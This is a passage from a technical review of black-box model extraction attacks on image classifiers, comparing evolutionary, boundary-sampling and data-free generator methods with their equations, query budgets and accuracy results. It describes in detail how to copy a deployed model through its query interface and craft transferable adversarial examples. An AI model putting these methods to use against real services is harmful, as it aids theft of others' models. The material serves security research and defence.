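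A third reviewer asked whether Black-Box Ripper used the same generators as DeGAN. Bărbălău and colleagues replied that the architectures were equivalent. But Addepalli and colleagues used a DCGAN for DeGAN, an earlier design than the ProGAN and SNGAN named in the published Black-Box Ripper paper. Some of Black-Box Ripper's lead over DeGAN may therefore come from a better generator.

The same reviewer found the data sets too small and doubted that the attack would work on a victim with many classes. Bărbălău and colleagues pointed to the monkey experiments, in which the networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, and to the 143 kinds of cats and dogs in one of the proxy sets. The reviewer accepted this and raised the score. But the 143 classes are in the generator's training data, and every victim in the paper has ten classes. The meta-review recommended accepting the paper but still listed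 the small data sets as a limitation.

More classes would make the attack harder. The number of searches grows with the number of classes, so producing 500 images for each of the 200 species in the bird classifier that Knockoff Nets copied would take 100,000 searches, or up to 23 million queries. Each search would probably also be harder, since the victim must assign high confidence to one particular species of sparrow and not to any of the similar ones.

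## Boundary-aware extraction, which evolves images until the model is unsure

Black-Box Ripper evolves images until the victim classifies one with high confidence, then discards the others from that search. *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling* (Biton Dor and Mirsky, 2024) introduces Boundary Aware Model-extraction (BAM), which instead favours images the victim classifies with low confidence and trains the substitute on every image sent to the victim. BAM also drops the generator, starting its search from random noise and altering the pixels directly.

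The attacker needs soft labels, but doesn't need photographs, a pretrained network or any knowledge of what the victim classifies. Biton Dor and Mirsky call this a strict black-box attack. They say Black-Box Ripper doesn't qualify because its attacker has to choose proxy data. They claim to produce better copies with 10 to 600 times fewer queries. Their paper won the best-paper award at AISec 2024, a workshop on AI and security.

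### Mutating noise instead of pictures

If f(x) is the victim's list of probabilities for an image x, the fitness of x is

$$\text{Fitness}(x) = -\max_i f_i(x),$$

so the fittest image is the one whose most probable class has the lowest probability. The attack has three settings: the population size N, the number k of images that survive each selection, and the number of generations I.

1. Create N images of random noise, spread widely over the input space.
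2. Send all N to the victim and store them, with its answers, as training data.
3. Select the k images with the highest fitness.
4. Make N new images by adding noise to copies of the selected ones.
5. Return to point 2 until the victim has answered I populations, then train the substitute on everything stored.

For the small images of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, N is 20,000 and k is 6,000, so each selected image has 3.3 children on average. The parents don't join the next population, so the attacker has no reason to send an image twice, and every query adds a new training pair. But the best score can get worse from one generation to the next, which can't happen in Black-Box Ripper because it keeps its elite.

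An attacker who knows nothing about the inputs can't know how large a mutation should be, so BAM sets the scale from the current population of N images. The span $w_i$ of pixel i is the difference between its highest and lowest values in that population, and the mutation adds a random number between $-\gamma w_i$ and $\gamma w_i$ to the pixel, with γ = 1/10. A pixel that ranges from 0 to 255 changes by at most 25.5, and one that ranges from 0 to 1 by at most 0.1. A child of a uniform noise image is then about one seventh as far from its parent as two unrelated noise images are from each other.

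The span can grow by up to a fifth per generation, since the noise can push each end outwards by a tenth of its width. The paper's pseudo-code has no step that brings the pixels back into a valid range. An attacker would have to add one to use an interface that accepts ordinary image files.

Many evolutionary algorithms also use crossover, which combines parts of two parents. Biton Dor and Mirsky leave it out because they want to explore the input space and use each image as a data point, not search for the best solution. Crossover would probably also undo some of the progress, because if one parent lies between "cat" and "dog" and the other between "ship" and "lorry", a mixture of their pixels may not lie near any boundary.

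They leave out the generator because training one would require either proxy data or, as in the data-free attack DFME, millions of queries during the attack. Without a generator, the images will probably keep looking like static. The attack can still succeed if the victim's boundaries among noise images reveal enough about its boundaries among photographs. That is a considerable assumption, since the Fashion-MNIST copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained agreed with their original much less often on random pixels than on test images.

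### Along the boundary to a third class

Suppose the victim model classifies images as cats, dogs or foxes, and gives one noise image probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 respectively. The table shows a made-up line of descendants of that image.

| Stage | Cat | Dog | Fox | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.90 |
| A later descendant | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.72 |
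| Cat–dog boundary | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 | −0.49 |
| Further along it | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.15 | −0.43 |
| Near all three classes | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | −0.35 |

At first, any mutation that lowers "cat" improves the fitness, but this stops at the cat–dog boundary. A child with 0.44 for "cat" and 0.53 for "dog" has a fitness of −0.53, worse than its parent's, because the highest probability now belongs to "dog". As long as "fox" stays at 0.03, the highest probability can't fall below 0.485. Only children with more "fox" can improve on that, so selection moves the population along the boundary towards the point where all three classes meet. Biton Dor and Mirsky observed this drift in their runs and call it boundary traversal.

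The fitness measures uncertainty, which is not quite the same as closeness to a boundary. With four classes, an image with the probabilities (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) lies exactly on a boundary, and one with (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) lies well inside the first class. BAM scores the second image higher because its top probability is lower. *SCME* (2023), which introduced another data-free attack, checks how close its queries are to the boundary by the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is 0 for the first image and 0.20 for the second. The attack in *Marich* (2023) picks queries from public data partly by entropy, which would favour the same image as BAM. With only two classes, all these measures rank images the same way. With ten, BAM's later generations may gather where many classes meet, although the stored data also include the earlier generations that passed through two-class boundaries.

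The fitness function also doesn't reward variety. With 3.3 children per parent, the descendants of a single noise image could fill the population after nine generations if selection always favoured them. Biton Dor and Mirsky found that accuracy levels off after a certain number of generations. They attribute this to the search no longer finding new stretches of boundary, and suggest restarting it from fresh noise.

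With hard labels, the attacker couldn't compute the fitness. Some attacks follow a boundary using only hard labels, but they try to recover the exact parameters and need to know the boundary's precise direction. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the attacker has to distinguish a real bend in the boundary, where a unit in the network switches on or off, from a false bend caused by measurement noise. According to the paper, how much effort this takes in practice on trained deep networks remains unresolved. BAM only has to place images near the boundary, so small errors do little harm.

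### CloudLeak, which uses the substitute to find the boundary

*CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) had already sent images from near the boundary to commercial services. It used far fewer queries, but its attacker starts with much more: some photographs related to the victim's task and a network that someone else has trained on a large image collection. The attacker uses this network as the substitute, freezing its early layers, which recognise general visual features, and retraining only the last few on the victim's answers.

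The attacker also uses the substitute to choose which images to send. Because the attacker can see the substitute's weights, they can calculate how to alter a photograph until the substitute only just misclassifies it. Such an image lies near the substitute's boundary and, if the two models are similar, near the victim's too. The attacker sends a batch of these images, retrains the substitute on the answers and repeats the process. BAM has to query the victim to learn whether an image is near the boundary, whereas CloudLeak uses the substitute to estimate this before sending the image.

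Yu and colleagues compared several ways of altering the photographs, including their own method, FeatureFool, which changes a photograph so that the network's internal features for it resemble those of a picture from another class. The table compares substitutes trained on FeatureFool images with those trained on the same number of random, unaltered photographs.

| Service | Queries | Victim | Random photographs | FeatureFool |
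|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 2,150 | 77.9% | 70.0% | 76.1% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 2,550 | 90.7% | 79.2% | 88.1% |
| Clarifai, offensive images | 1,500 | 92.1% | 76.1% | 91.6% |
| Face++, emotions | 2,000 | 72.1% | 58.1% | 70.8% |

The altered photographs added between 6 and 16 percentage points. With more queries, this advantage shrank for the traffic signs, from 22 points at 1,290 queries to 6 at 2,150, but grew for the offensive-image classifier, from 11 points at 500 queries to 16 at 1,500. The second result conflicts with Yu and colleagues' statement that the advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows.

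Yu and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain the advantage. In p dimensions, its boundary is a flat surface, and about p points on that surface are enough to determine it. Many more are needed if the points are chosen at random. This can't be the whole explanation for their results, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions and they needed only about 2,000 queries. The low query count must be due mostly to the pretrained layers, which reduced each picture to features that already separated most of the classes.

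In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran and colleagues (2024) similarly find that, for extraction in general, access to data from the victim's domain matters more than how the attacker chooses queries. BAM's attacker has no such data, so BAM is a hard test of what the choice of queries can achieve by itself.

### How many queries BAM needs

The query budget is the population size times the number of generations. For the two small data sets, Biton Dor and Mirsky used populations of 20,000 images, with 30 generations (600,000 queries) for one and 40 (800,000 queries) for the other. For 10 Monkey Species, which has larger pictures, they ran 140 generations of 10,000 images (1.4 million queries). Their description of the set-up gives 30 generations for CIFAR-10 and 40 for Fashion-MNIST, but their table of query counts and their discussion of the settings give the reverse, which is more plausible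 because CIFAR-10 is harder. The table lists 0.62, 0.82 and 1.41 million queries, in each case one population more than the pseudo-code would send.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAM | 0.62 million | 0.82 million | 1.41 million |
| DFME | 10 million | 10 million | 9.16 million |
| DeGAN | 12.21 million | 12.21 million | 12.21 million |
| Black-Box Ripper | 410 million | 604 million | 86 million |

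BAM used 6 to 20 times fewer queries than DFME and DeGAN, and 61 to 737 times fewer than Black-Box Ripper, so "10 to 600" is a fair summary. But the counts for Black-Box Ripper are much higher than its description suggests, since evolving 50,000 images should take at most 11.5 million queries. The counts make sense if the program evolves a new set of images in every epoch. Over 200 epochs, that would be ten million searches at about 60 queries each, within the range of 30 to 230 per search. Reusing one stored set would take a small fraction of those queries. Bărbălău and colleagues deliberately ignored the number of queries when they designed Black-Box Ripper, so BAM's largest savings are over an attack that had not been optimized for efficiency.

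Biton Dor and Mirsky also compare the number of queries with the size of the victim's training set. They report 4.28 queries per training image for the monkey data set and call this close to the ideal of one to one. With 1.41 million queries, that ratio would require about 329,000 photographs, but the public monkey collection has only about 1,400, so the real ratio is probably closer to 1,000 to 1. The ratios for the two small data sets, 12.4 and 16.4, are roughly right.

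A simpler attack published a month earlier saved even more queries. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) reports that preparing the queries and training the copy more carefully beat a classical generator-based attack on CIFAR-10 by over 50 percentage points, with one two-hundredth of the queries. Its assumptions may be looser than BAM's, but the result suggests that the generator-based attacks of the time used queries very wastefully, so an attack that needs a tenth as many can still be far from the minimum.

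### Accuracy against the earlier attacks

Biton Dor and Mirsky trained a ResNet-18 with random starting weights as the substitute for each data set. The victims were an 11-layer convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, the AlexNet from the Black-Box Ripper experiments for CIFAR-10 and another ResNet-18 for the monkey data set. DeGAN's results are for the better of two learning rates.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Monkeys |
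|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 93.1% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| BAM | 86.3% | 74.6% | 73.5% |
| Black-Box Ripper | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| DeGAN | 71% | 70% | 15% |
| DFME | 58.5% | 58% | 61.7% |
| CloudLeak, related images | 67.1% | 36.2% | 12% |
| CloudLeak, noise | 74.9% | 19% | 12% |

BAM made the best copy in every column. It leads Black-Box Ripper by 3.3, 3.6 and 10.5 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative gains of roughly 4, 5 and 16.6%. The paper's table also includes *DisGUIDE*, a data-free attack by Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, whose copies reached only 22%, 36% and 19%.

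Several of these baselines did so badly that the comparison is not very informative about them. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so DeGAN and both versions of CloudLeak learned almost nothing about the monkeys. On real services, CloudLeak had come within about two percentage points of the victim's accuracy using a few thousand queries. Biton Dor and Mirsky found no working public code for CloudLeak, so they wrote their own and ran it on a million or more images per data set. In the noise version, they also replaced CloudLeak's related photographs with random pixels. Their results show that CloudLeak works poorly in this set-up, but they don't show that BAM would beat it when the attacker has a good pretrained network and suitable photographs.

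BAM and Black-Box Ripper are closer than they look in the table. In their own experiments on the same AlexNet, Bărbălău and colleagues reached 76.5% to 79.0% with ten or more proxy classes, compared with BAM's 74.6%. Only their copy from landscape photographs did worse, at 69.9%. Their monkey copies reached 69.4% and 71.6%, just below BAM's 73.5%, although their victim was only 77.4% accurate and BAM's was 90.0% accurate. The substitutes also differed, since Bărbălău and colleagues used a half-sized AlexNet for CIFAR-10. So there is no clear evidence that BAM makes more accurate copies than a well-run Black-Box Ripper. It is still remarkable that BAM comes this close without any photographs and with at most about 1.4 million queries.

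Biton Dor and Mirsky also describe Black-Box Ripper differently from its own paper. In their account, the attacker trains a GAN using the confidence of a second classifier, sends the victim millions of random images from it and trains the substitute on the most confident ones. But Bărbălău and colleagues train the generator on proxy data alone, keep it fixed and mutate the latent vectors in response to the victim's outputs. Biton Dor and Mirsky also claim that such attacks select proxy data to match the victim's. Bărbălău and colleagues didn't do this, and one of their generators for the monkeys was trained only on human portraits. These errors needn't have affected the measurements, because Biton Dor and Mirsky ran the published code with its default settings. But the errors make the two attacks look less alike than they are, since both mutate candidates and select them by the victim's probabilities.

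A further experiment tried three more victim architectures, with a modified ResNet-18 as the substitute each time.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | BAM | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 83.0% | 63% | 55% (Black-Box Ripper) |
| ResNet9 | 80.8% | 55% | 52% (DeGAN) |
| DenseNet | 77.1% | 61% | 58% (DeGAN) |

BAM again made the best copies, using about a million queries, while DeGAN used 12 million and Black-Box Ripper 200 million. But BAM's copies were 16 to 26 points less accurate than their victims, compared with only 8 points for the AlexNet. The ranking of the attacks is therefore more consistent than the quality of BAM's copies, and the paper's claim that BAM keeps "performance comparable to the victim model in all cases" is too strong.

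### Transfer of adversarial examples

A substitute that reproduces the victim's boundaries should be especially useful for making adversarial examples. Biton Dor and Mirsky tested this with projected gradient descent, which follows the substitute's gradients in small steps to find an alteration that changes the predicted class. They altered each test image in ten steps, changing each pixel by at most 30/255 of the brightness range, and sent the altered image to the victim.

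| Substitute from | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Monkeys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM | 87.6% | 90.4% | 68.7% | 82.2% |
| Black-Box Ripper | 44.0% | 86.6% | 49.7% | 60.1% |
| DeGAN (better on average) | 35.0% | 85.0% | 9.2% | 43.1% |
| DFME | 36.0% | 35.0% | 10.7% | 27.2% |

The rise in the average transfer rate from 60% to 82% comes mostly from Fashion-MNIST, where the rate doubled, and from the monkey dataset. On CIFAR-10, BAM is less than 4 points ahead of Black-Box Ripper. An alteration of up to 30/255 is fairly large, so random noise of the same strength might have made the victim misclassify some of the images. A test with such noise would have shown how much of each transfer rate came from the substitute.

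Biton Dor and Mirsky also used the transfer rate as their measure of fidelity. They didn't report agreement on ordinary test images, so it is unclear how often BAM's copies repeat the victim's mistakes.

### Confident and uncertain samples

To test whether the uncertain images made the difference, Biton Dor and Mirsky reversed the sign of the fitness in the same search, so that it favoured confident images. They also tried two mixtures. Each cell gives the copy's accuracy, followed by its transfer rate.

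| Training images | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 86.3% / 87.6% | 74.6% / 90.4% | 73.5% / 68.7% |
| Confident | 73.9% / 74.6% | 73.7% / 88.9% | 68.3% / 48.2% |
| Both, twice the queries | 83.6% / 91.5% | 76.5% / 92.2% | 67.6% / 58.4% |
| Half of each | 83.2% / 90.7% | 74.4% / 88.1% | 60.7% / 43.6% |

With the same number of queries, uncertain images produced a copy that was more accurate by 12.4 points on Fashion-MNIST, 5.2 on the monkeys and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. The paper reports an uncertainty of about one point in these accuracies, so the choice of images made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

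Uncertain answers should be more informative because the same change in log-odds changes the probability more near the boundary. For a two-class victim, a rise of 0.5 in the log-odds changes the probability from 0.50 to 0.62 at the boundary. Far from the boundary, the same rise might change it from 0.99990 to 0.99994, a difference that would disappear if the interface rounded to three decimals. A substitute can therefore fit confident answers well and still place the boundary wrongly. *Mind the Boundary*, by Yang, Cao and colleagues, applies a related idea to ordinary training by selecting a small part of a data set according to how well it reconstructs the boundary of a network trained on the whole set.

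Confident images show which patterns the victim associates most strongly with a class, and a copy can learn these patterns from relatively few examples. Biton Dor and Mirsky found that confident images produced better copies during the first few generations, and fell behind only once the uncertain images had covered enough of the boundary. An attacker with a small query budget might therefore do better by evolving confident images, as Black-Box Ripper does.

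Confident images may also help with adversarial examples. An attacker computes these by starting from a test photograph, which is often far from any boundary, and following the substitute's gradients. If the substitute has trained only near the boundaries, its gradients elsewhere may be poor. Biton Dor and Mirsky use this to explain why running both searches raised the transfer rate on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the monkey images, though, an even mixture of the two kinds gave lower accuracy and transfer than either kind alone, despite twice as much training data. Their explanation does not account for this. Either the two kinds of images interfere with each other in training, or the monkey results vary more between runs than the reported uncertainty suggests.

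The reversed search is also a poor substitute for Black-Box Ripper's strategy because it has no target classes to keep the training set balanced. It rewards confidence in any class, so if the victim model classifies most static as "bag" with high confidence, the training set may consist mostly of images labelled "bag". Class imbalance may account for some of the 12.4 points on Fashion-MNIST.

Biton Dor and Mirsky conclude that the evolutionary search makes BAM efficient and that the uncertain images make it accurate. The experiment can't support the conclusion about efficiency, because both searches also kept every query for training. With 820,000 queries on CIFAR-10, BAM gets 820,000 training images, whereas Black-Box Ripper would get about 3,600 to 27,000. This gives BAM 30 to 230 times as many training pairs per query, which could explain much of why it needs fewer queries. The benefit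 is smaller than that factor, because siblings differ by only a little noise and so are partly redundant.

An attack with the same budget but no evolution would have separated the two effects. The closest comparison is the noise version of CloudLeak, which reached 74.9% on Fashion-MNIST, slightly better than the evolved confident images. Evolution may therefore add little on that dataset unless it targets the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the noise version reached only 19%, while both evolved sets reached about 74%. This suggests that unguided noise fails on harder data no matter how much of it the attacker keeps, but CloudLeak differs from BAM in too many other ways for a firm conclusion.

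### Filters, replications and later attacks

Ordinary customers seldom send images that leave a classifier undecided, and Biton Dor and Mirsky acknowledge that an owner could detect BAM from the many uncertain answers its queries produce. They suggest spreading the queries over several accounts, but didn't test this. They also point out that some owners can't safely refuse an input. A car that ignored suspicious camera images might ignore a real obstacle.

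BAM's images have a more obvious weakness, which is that they resemble random noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, but in noise they are unrelated, and mutating each pixel independently does not make them similar. An owner could try to reject such images before they reach the classifier. This defence would be less effective against Black-Box Ripper, whose images come from a generator trained on photographs. No published test of BAM against such a filter was known as of October 2026. An attacker might respond by rewarding smoothness along with uncertainty, which would make the search harder and probably require more queries.

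By then, no independent replication of BAM had come to light either, nor had any later extraction attack that chooses its queries by evolutionary search. Two surveys suggest that the approach has remained rare. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) cites a single work for the use of evolutionary algorithms to optimise queries. In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) list adversarial inputs, triggers for hidden behaviour, prompts, external knowledge and attack strategies as the targets of evolutionary search in attacks, but not queries for copying a model. Biton Dor and Mirsky have published their code, so other researchers could check the most surprising result, that a CIFAR-10 copy trained only on evolved noise classified three quarters of real photographs correctly.

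## Data-free extraction, which trains a generator on estimated gradients

In both evolutionary attacks, only the substitute learns from the victim's answers. Black-Box Ripper keeps its generator fixed, and BAM has none. Another family of attacks also trains the generator on those answers, so that its images become more useful over time. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) developed this approach in *MAZE* at about the same time as Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) did in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME). Their attacker starts with an untrained generator and an untrained substitute, has no photographs and doesn't know the victim's architecture, but does need the interface to return soft labels.

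Truong and colleagues first measured how much accuracy a copy loses when the attacker lacks suitable photographs. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose own accuracy was 95.5%, using at most 50,000 pictures from other collections. Photographs from CIFAR-100 gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy, house numbers from SVHN gave 66.6%, and handwritten digits from MNIST gave 37.2%. Random noise gave 10.0%, no better than guessing. But when the victim was a classifier of house numbers, noise produced a copy with 84.1% accuracy. The choice of images therefore matters much more for a hard task than for an easy one.

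### Two networks with opposite aims

The generator G turns a random latent vector z into an image G(z). The victim V and the substitute S both classify it, and a loss L measures how far their answers differ. The attack pursues the objective

$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L\big(V(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random vectors. In each round, the attacker first holds S fixed and adjusts G to increase the disagreement. Then the attacker holds G fixed and trains S on fresh images to reduce it. An image on which the two models already agree can't teach the substitute anything, so its value falls as the substitute improves. BAM's fitness has no such feedback, because it depends on the victim alone.

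MAZE measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k V_k \ln (V_k / S_k)$, which is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value. The victim gives the cat photograph probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the substitute gives it 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, so the divergence is 0.99 − 0.85 = 0.14. Halving a small gap between the models' probabilities cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter. The divergence therefore flattens out as the models approach each other, and the generator gets a very weak signal. DFME instead adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits, and this sum only halves when the gaps halve. In the DFME experiments on CIFAR-10, this change raised the copy's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%.

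The interface doesn't return logits, so Truong and colleagues take the logarithms of the probabilities and subtract their mean. This method estimates the cat photograph's logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 as 0.97, −0.03 and −0.93. The differences between them are right, but each value is too low by 1.03, the mean of the true logits. In the three large networks they checked, that mean was almost exactly zero, so the error was negligible. Without the subtraction, the CIFAR-10 copy reached only 73.2%.

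### Estimating the missing gradient

To adjust the generator's weights $\theta_G$, the attacker needs the gradient of L with respect to them. The chain rule splits it into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}, \qquad x = G(z).$$

The attacker owns the generator and can compute the second factor exactly. The first factor is how the disagreement changes with each pixel, and computing it exactly requires the victim's weights. The attacker can instead estimate it from queries. This takes far fewer queries than estimating the whole gradient, because a small colour image has 3,072 values and the generator has millions of weights.

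The estimate uses forward differences. The attacker queries the image x, then shifts it by a tiny step ε in a random direction u of length 1 and queries it again. If g is the true gradient, the change in L divided by ε is approximately g · u, the slope of L in that direction. Multiplying the slope by u gives the part of g that lies along u. In d dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/d of the gradient, so the attacker multiplies the result by d. Averaging over m directions gives

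$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d \, \frac{L(x + \epsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\epsilon} \, u_i .$$

Suppose an image has only two pixels, its loss is 1, and the true gradient, unknown to the attacker, is (3, 1). With ε = 0.001, a shift in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the loss to 1.0026. The slope is 2.6, and the first estimate is 2 × 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16). A shift in the direction (0.8, −0.6) raises the loss to 1.0018 and gives the estimate (2.88, −2.16). The average of the two estimates is (3, 1), which is exact because the two directions are at right angles and there are only two dimensions. In general the average is approximate.

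If the attacker had drawn (−0.6, −0.8) first, the loss would have fallen to 0.9974. The slope would have been −2.6, and its minus sign would have cancelled those in the direction, giving the same estimate of (3.12, 4.16). So even an estimate from a single direction points uphill, as long as the step is small enough. But with 3,072 pixel values it points uphill only slightly, at an average angle of about 89 degrees to the true gradient.

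DFME estimates the gradient from just one direction per image, which turned out to be enough. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, the CIFAR-10 copy never exceeded 20% accuracy, which confirms that training depends on the estimate's weak tendency to point uphill. The errors presumably cancel in part because every image in a batch of 256 contributes to the same generator.

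Estimating the gradient for one image takes m + 1 queries. If a round has $N_G$ generator steps and $N_S$ substitute steps, each with a batch of B images, it costs

$$B\,\big(N_G(m+1) + N_S\big)$$

queries. Both attacks use one generator step and five substitute steps. MAZE has batches of 128 and ten directions, so a round takes 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries, of which 31% train the substitute. DFME has batches of 256 and one direction, so a round takes 256 × (2 + 5) = 1,792 queries, of which 71% train the substitute.

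Both attacks set ε to 0.001, which works only if the interface accepts very precise inputs. A step of this size, spread over 3,072 values, changes each one by about 0.00002 on a scale from −1 to 1. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores values in steps of about 0.008, so rounding would erase the change. An attacker could take larger steps, but the measured slope would then be less accurate.

### Budgets and accuracy

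Kariyappa and colleagues tested MAZE on four data sets, including GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes. They compared it with Knockoff Nets and with copies trained on random noise. The table also lists the main DFME results.

| Attack and data set | Queries | Victim | Copy | Knockoff Nets | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE, Fashion-MNIST | 30 million | 91.0% | 82.9% | 47.3% | 37.6% |
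| MAZE, SVHN | 30 million | 95.3% | 94.3% | 92.8% | 77.7% |
| MAZE, GTSRB | 30 million | 97.4% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 18.6% |
| MAZE, CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.3% | 89.9% | 82.6% | 10.0% |
| DFME, SVHN | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% | – | – |
| DFME, CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | – | – |

With 30 million queries, DFME's CIFAR-10 copy reached 89.9%, even though the images it learned from looked nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. Unrealistic training images can therefore produce a good copy of a difficult classifier, provided the attacker can send enough of them to the victim model.

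Attacks still need far fewer queries when suitable photographs are available. In the DFME paper's preliminary test, 50,000 CIFAR-100 pictures gave a better copy (93.5%) than 20 million generated queries. In the MAZE comparison, Knockoff Nets did better on traffic signs, and its poor result on Fashion-MNIST came from using handwritten digits as proxy data. Bărbălău and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs on a similar clothing classifier and got much better results.

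A few real images also help a data-free attack. Kariyappa and colleagues gave 100 of the victim's training images to a variant of MAZE, and trained the generator to imitate them as well as to provoke disagreement between the victim and the copy. To reach 90% of the victim's accuracy, this variant needed 1.25 million queries instead of 30 million on traffic signs, and 10 million instead of 30 million on CIFAR-10.

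More accurate gradient estimates seem to help only modestly. When Kariyappa and colleagues let MAZE use the victim's true gradients, accuracy rose by only 3.8% on average at reduced query budgets, and the gain was negligible at 30 million queries. Results for MAZE and DFME differ on how many directions to use when estimating the gradient. For MAZE on CIFAR-10, ten directions worked better than five or one, whereas DFME needed 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy with one direction and 20 million with ten. The attacks use different losses and update the generator differently, and either could explain the conflicting results.

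Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. Truong and colleagues could not obtain MAZE's code, so they rebuilt it from its description, and their CIFAR-10 copy reached only 45.6%. Later attempts to reproduce DFME's results also fell short. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) attacked the same type of CIFAR-10 victim with 30 million queries and got 59.1%, about 31 points below the original result. *MEGA* (Hong, Huang and Chen, 2022) used small networks for both victim and substitute, and its DFME copy of a Fashion-MNIST classifier reached 15.9%, despite using the original code with the recommended settings.

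One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues didn't rescale the victim's data to the generator's output range, reasoning that an attacker wouldn't know the right range. Truong and colleagues warn that the attack can be sensitive to its settings, and their query budgets exclude the queries used to find good ones. A real data-free attacker also couldn't compare settings by accuracy, because they would have no labelled test images.

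### When the interface returns only hard labels

Kariyappa and colleagues suggest hard labels as a natural defence against MAZE. A tiny shift in the input almost never changes the predicted class, so any change in L almost always comes from the substitute alone. The attacker can compute that change without querying the victim.

DFMS-HL, the hard-label attack by Sanyal and colleagues, trains the generator through the substitute, whose gradients the attacker can calculate exactly, so it doesn't estimate the victim's gradients. The generator's loss, $L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda H_{\text{batch}}$, uses two of the three terms in DeGAN's loss, with the substitute's outputs in place of the victim's. The first term keeps the images close to a reference collection, and the second spreads them evenly over the classes.

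In the starting phase, the attacker trains the generator as an ordinary GAN on the reference collection, sends the victim 50,000 images and trains a first substitute on the hard labels. This substitute is good enough to show which classes the generator neglects, so the attacker uses it to adjust the generator. The attacker then trains a new substitute from scratch with another 50,000 queries. In the main phase, the attacker alternates between training the generator and the substitute, using up to 8 million further queries, all to obtain labels for the substitute.

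The reference collection can be unrelated photographs or 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that even using these drawings is not truly data-free. The objection is technically fair, since the drawings convey that images contain edges and uniform areas, but anyone can produce them without knowing what the victim classifies.

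| Reference collection | Hard labels, 8 million queries | Soft labels, 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.5% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 unrelated classes | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40 unrelated classes | 92.1% | 94.0% |

The victim is a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy. With drawn shapes and hard labels, the copy came within 4 points of DFME's 88.1%, using less than half as many queries. Withholding the probabilities is therefore a weak defence on CIFAR-10. The table doesn't show exactly how much the probabilities help an attacker, because the soft-label copies also had more queries. Drawn shapes and hard labels worked less well with more classes. When the victim was a CIFAR-100 classifier with 78.5% accuracy, the copy reached 43.6%, compared with 72.8% when the reference collection was CIFAR-10.

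When the substitute guides the generator, the attacker must choose what kind of images to generate. In MEGA, Hong and colleagues train the generator to produce images that the substitute classifies with high confidence. Their copies needed only 340,000 queries for MNIST and 480,000 for Fashion-MNIST, but reached 89.4% and 52.0% accuracy, compared with 99.1% and 91.2% for the victims. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* that such confident images make it hard for a substitute to reproduce the victim's behaviour, and they train their generator to produce images near the decision boundary instead.

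Black-Box Ripper and BAM differ in the same way, and as with those two attacks, the right choice may depend on the budget. IDEAL, an attack designed for low budgets, sends the images on which the substitute is most confident, according to *CaBaGe* (2024).

### Why the copy's accuracy swings

DisGUIDE, by Rosenthal and colleagues, trains two substitutes and a generator that produces images on which they disagree. If the substitutes assign an image different classes, at least one differs from the victim, so training on the victim's label will correct it. The attacker can compute the disagreement without querying the victim, and hard labels are enough to train the substitutes.

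In a run against a CIFAR-10 classifier, Nguyen and colleagues found that the substitute trained by DisGUIDE would have had 51.4% accuracy if the attack had stopped after 7.4 million queries, and 74.1% if it had stopped after 8.8 million. Every update to the generator changes the kind of images it produces, and a substitute that trains on the new kind partly forgets what it learned from the old. Hong and colleagues had observed similar swings in earlier attacks, and attributed them to the opposing aims of the generator and substitute and the use of each batch for only one update. A data-free attacker has no real photographs with which to test the substitute and pick its best version, as researchers can, so the quality of the copy depends on when the attack happens to end.

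MetaDFME, which Nguyen and colleagues built on DisGUIDE, keeps a permanent generator and makes a temporary copy of it in each round. The temporary generator takes two small gradient steps towards images that divide the current substitutes and cover all classes evenly. It then produces the images for the victim. Afterwards the permanent generator, with weights θ, moves part of the way towards the temporary one, with weights $\hat{\theta}$:

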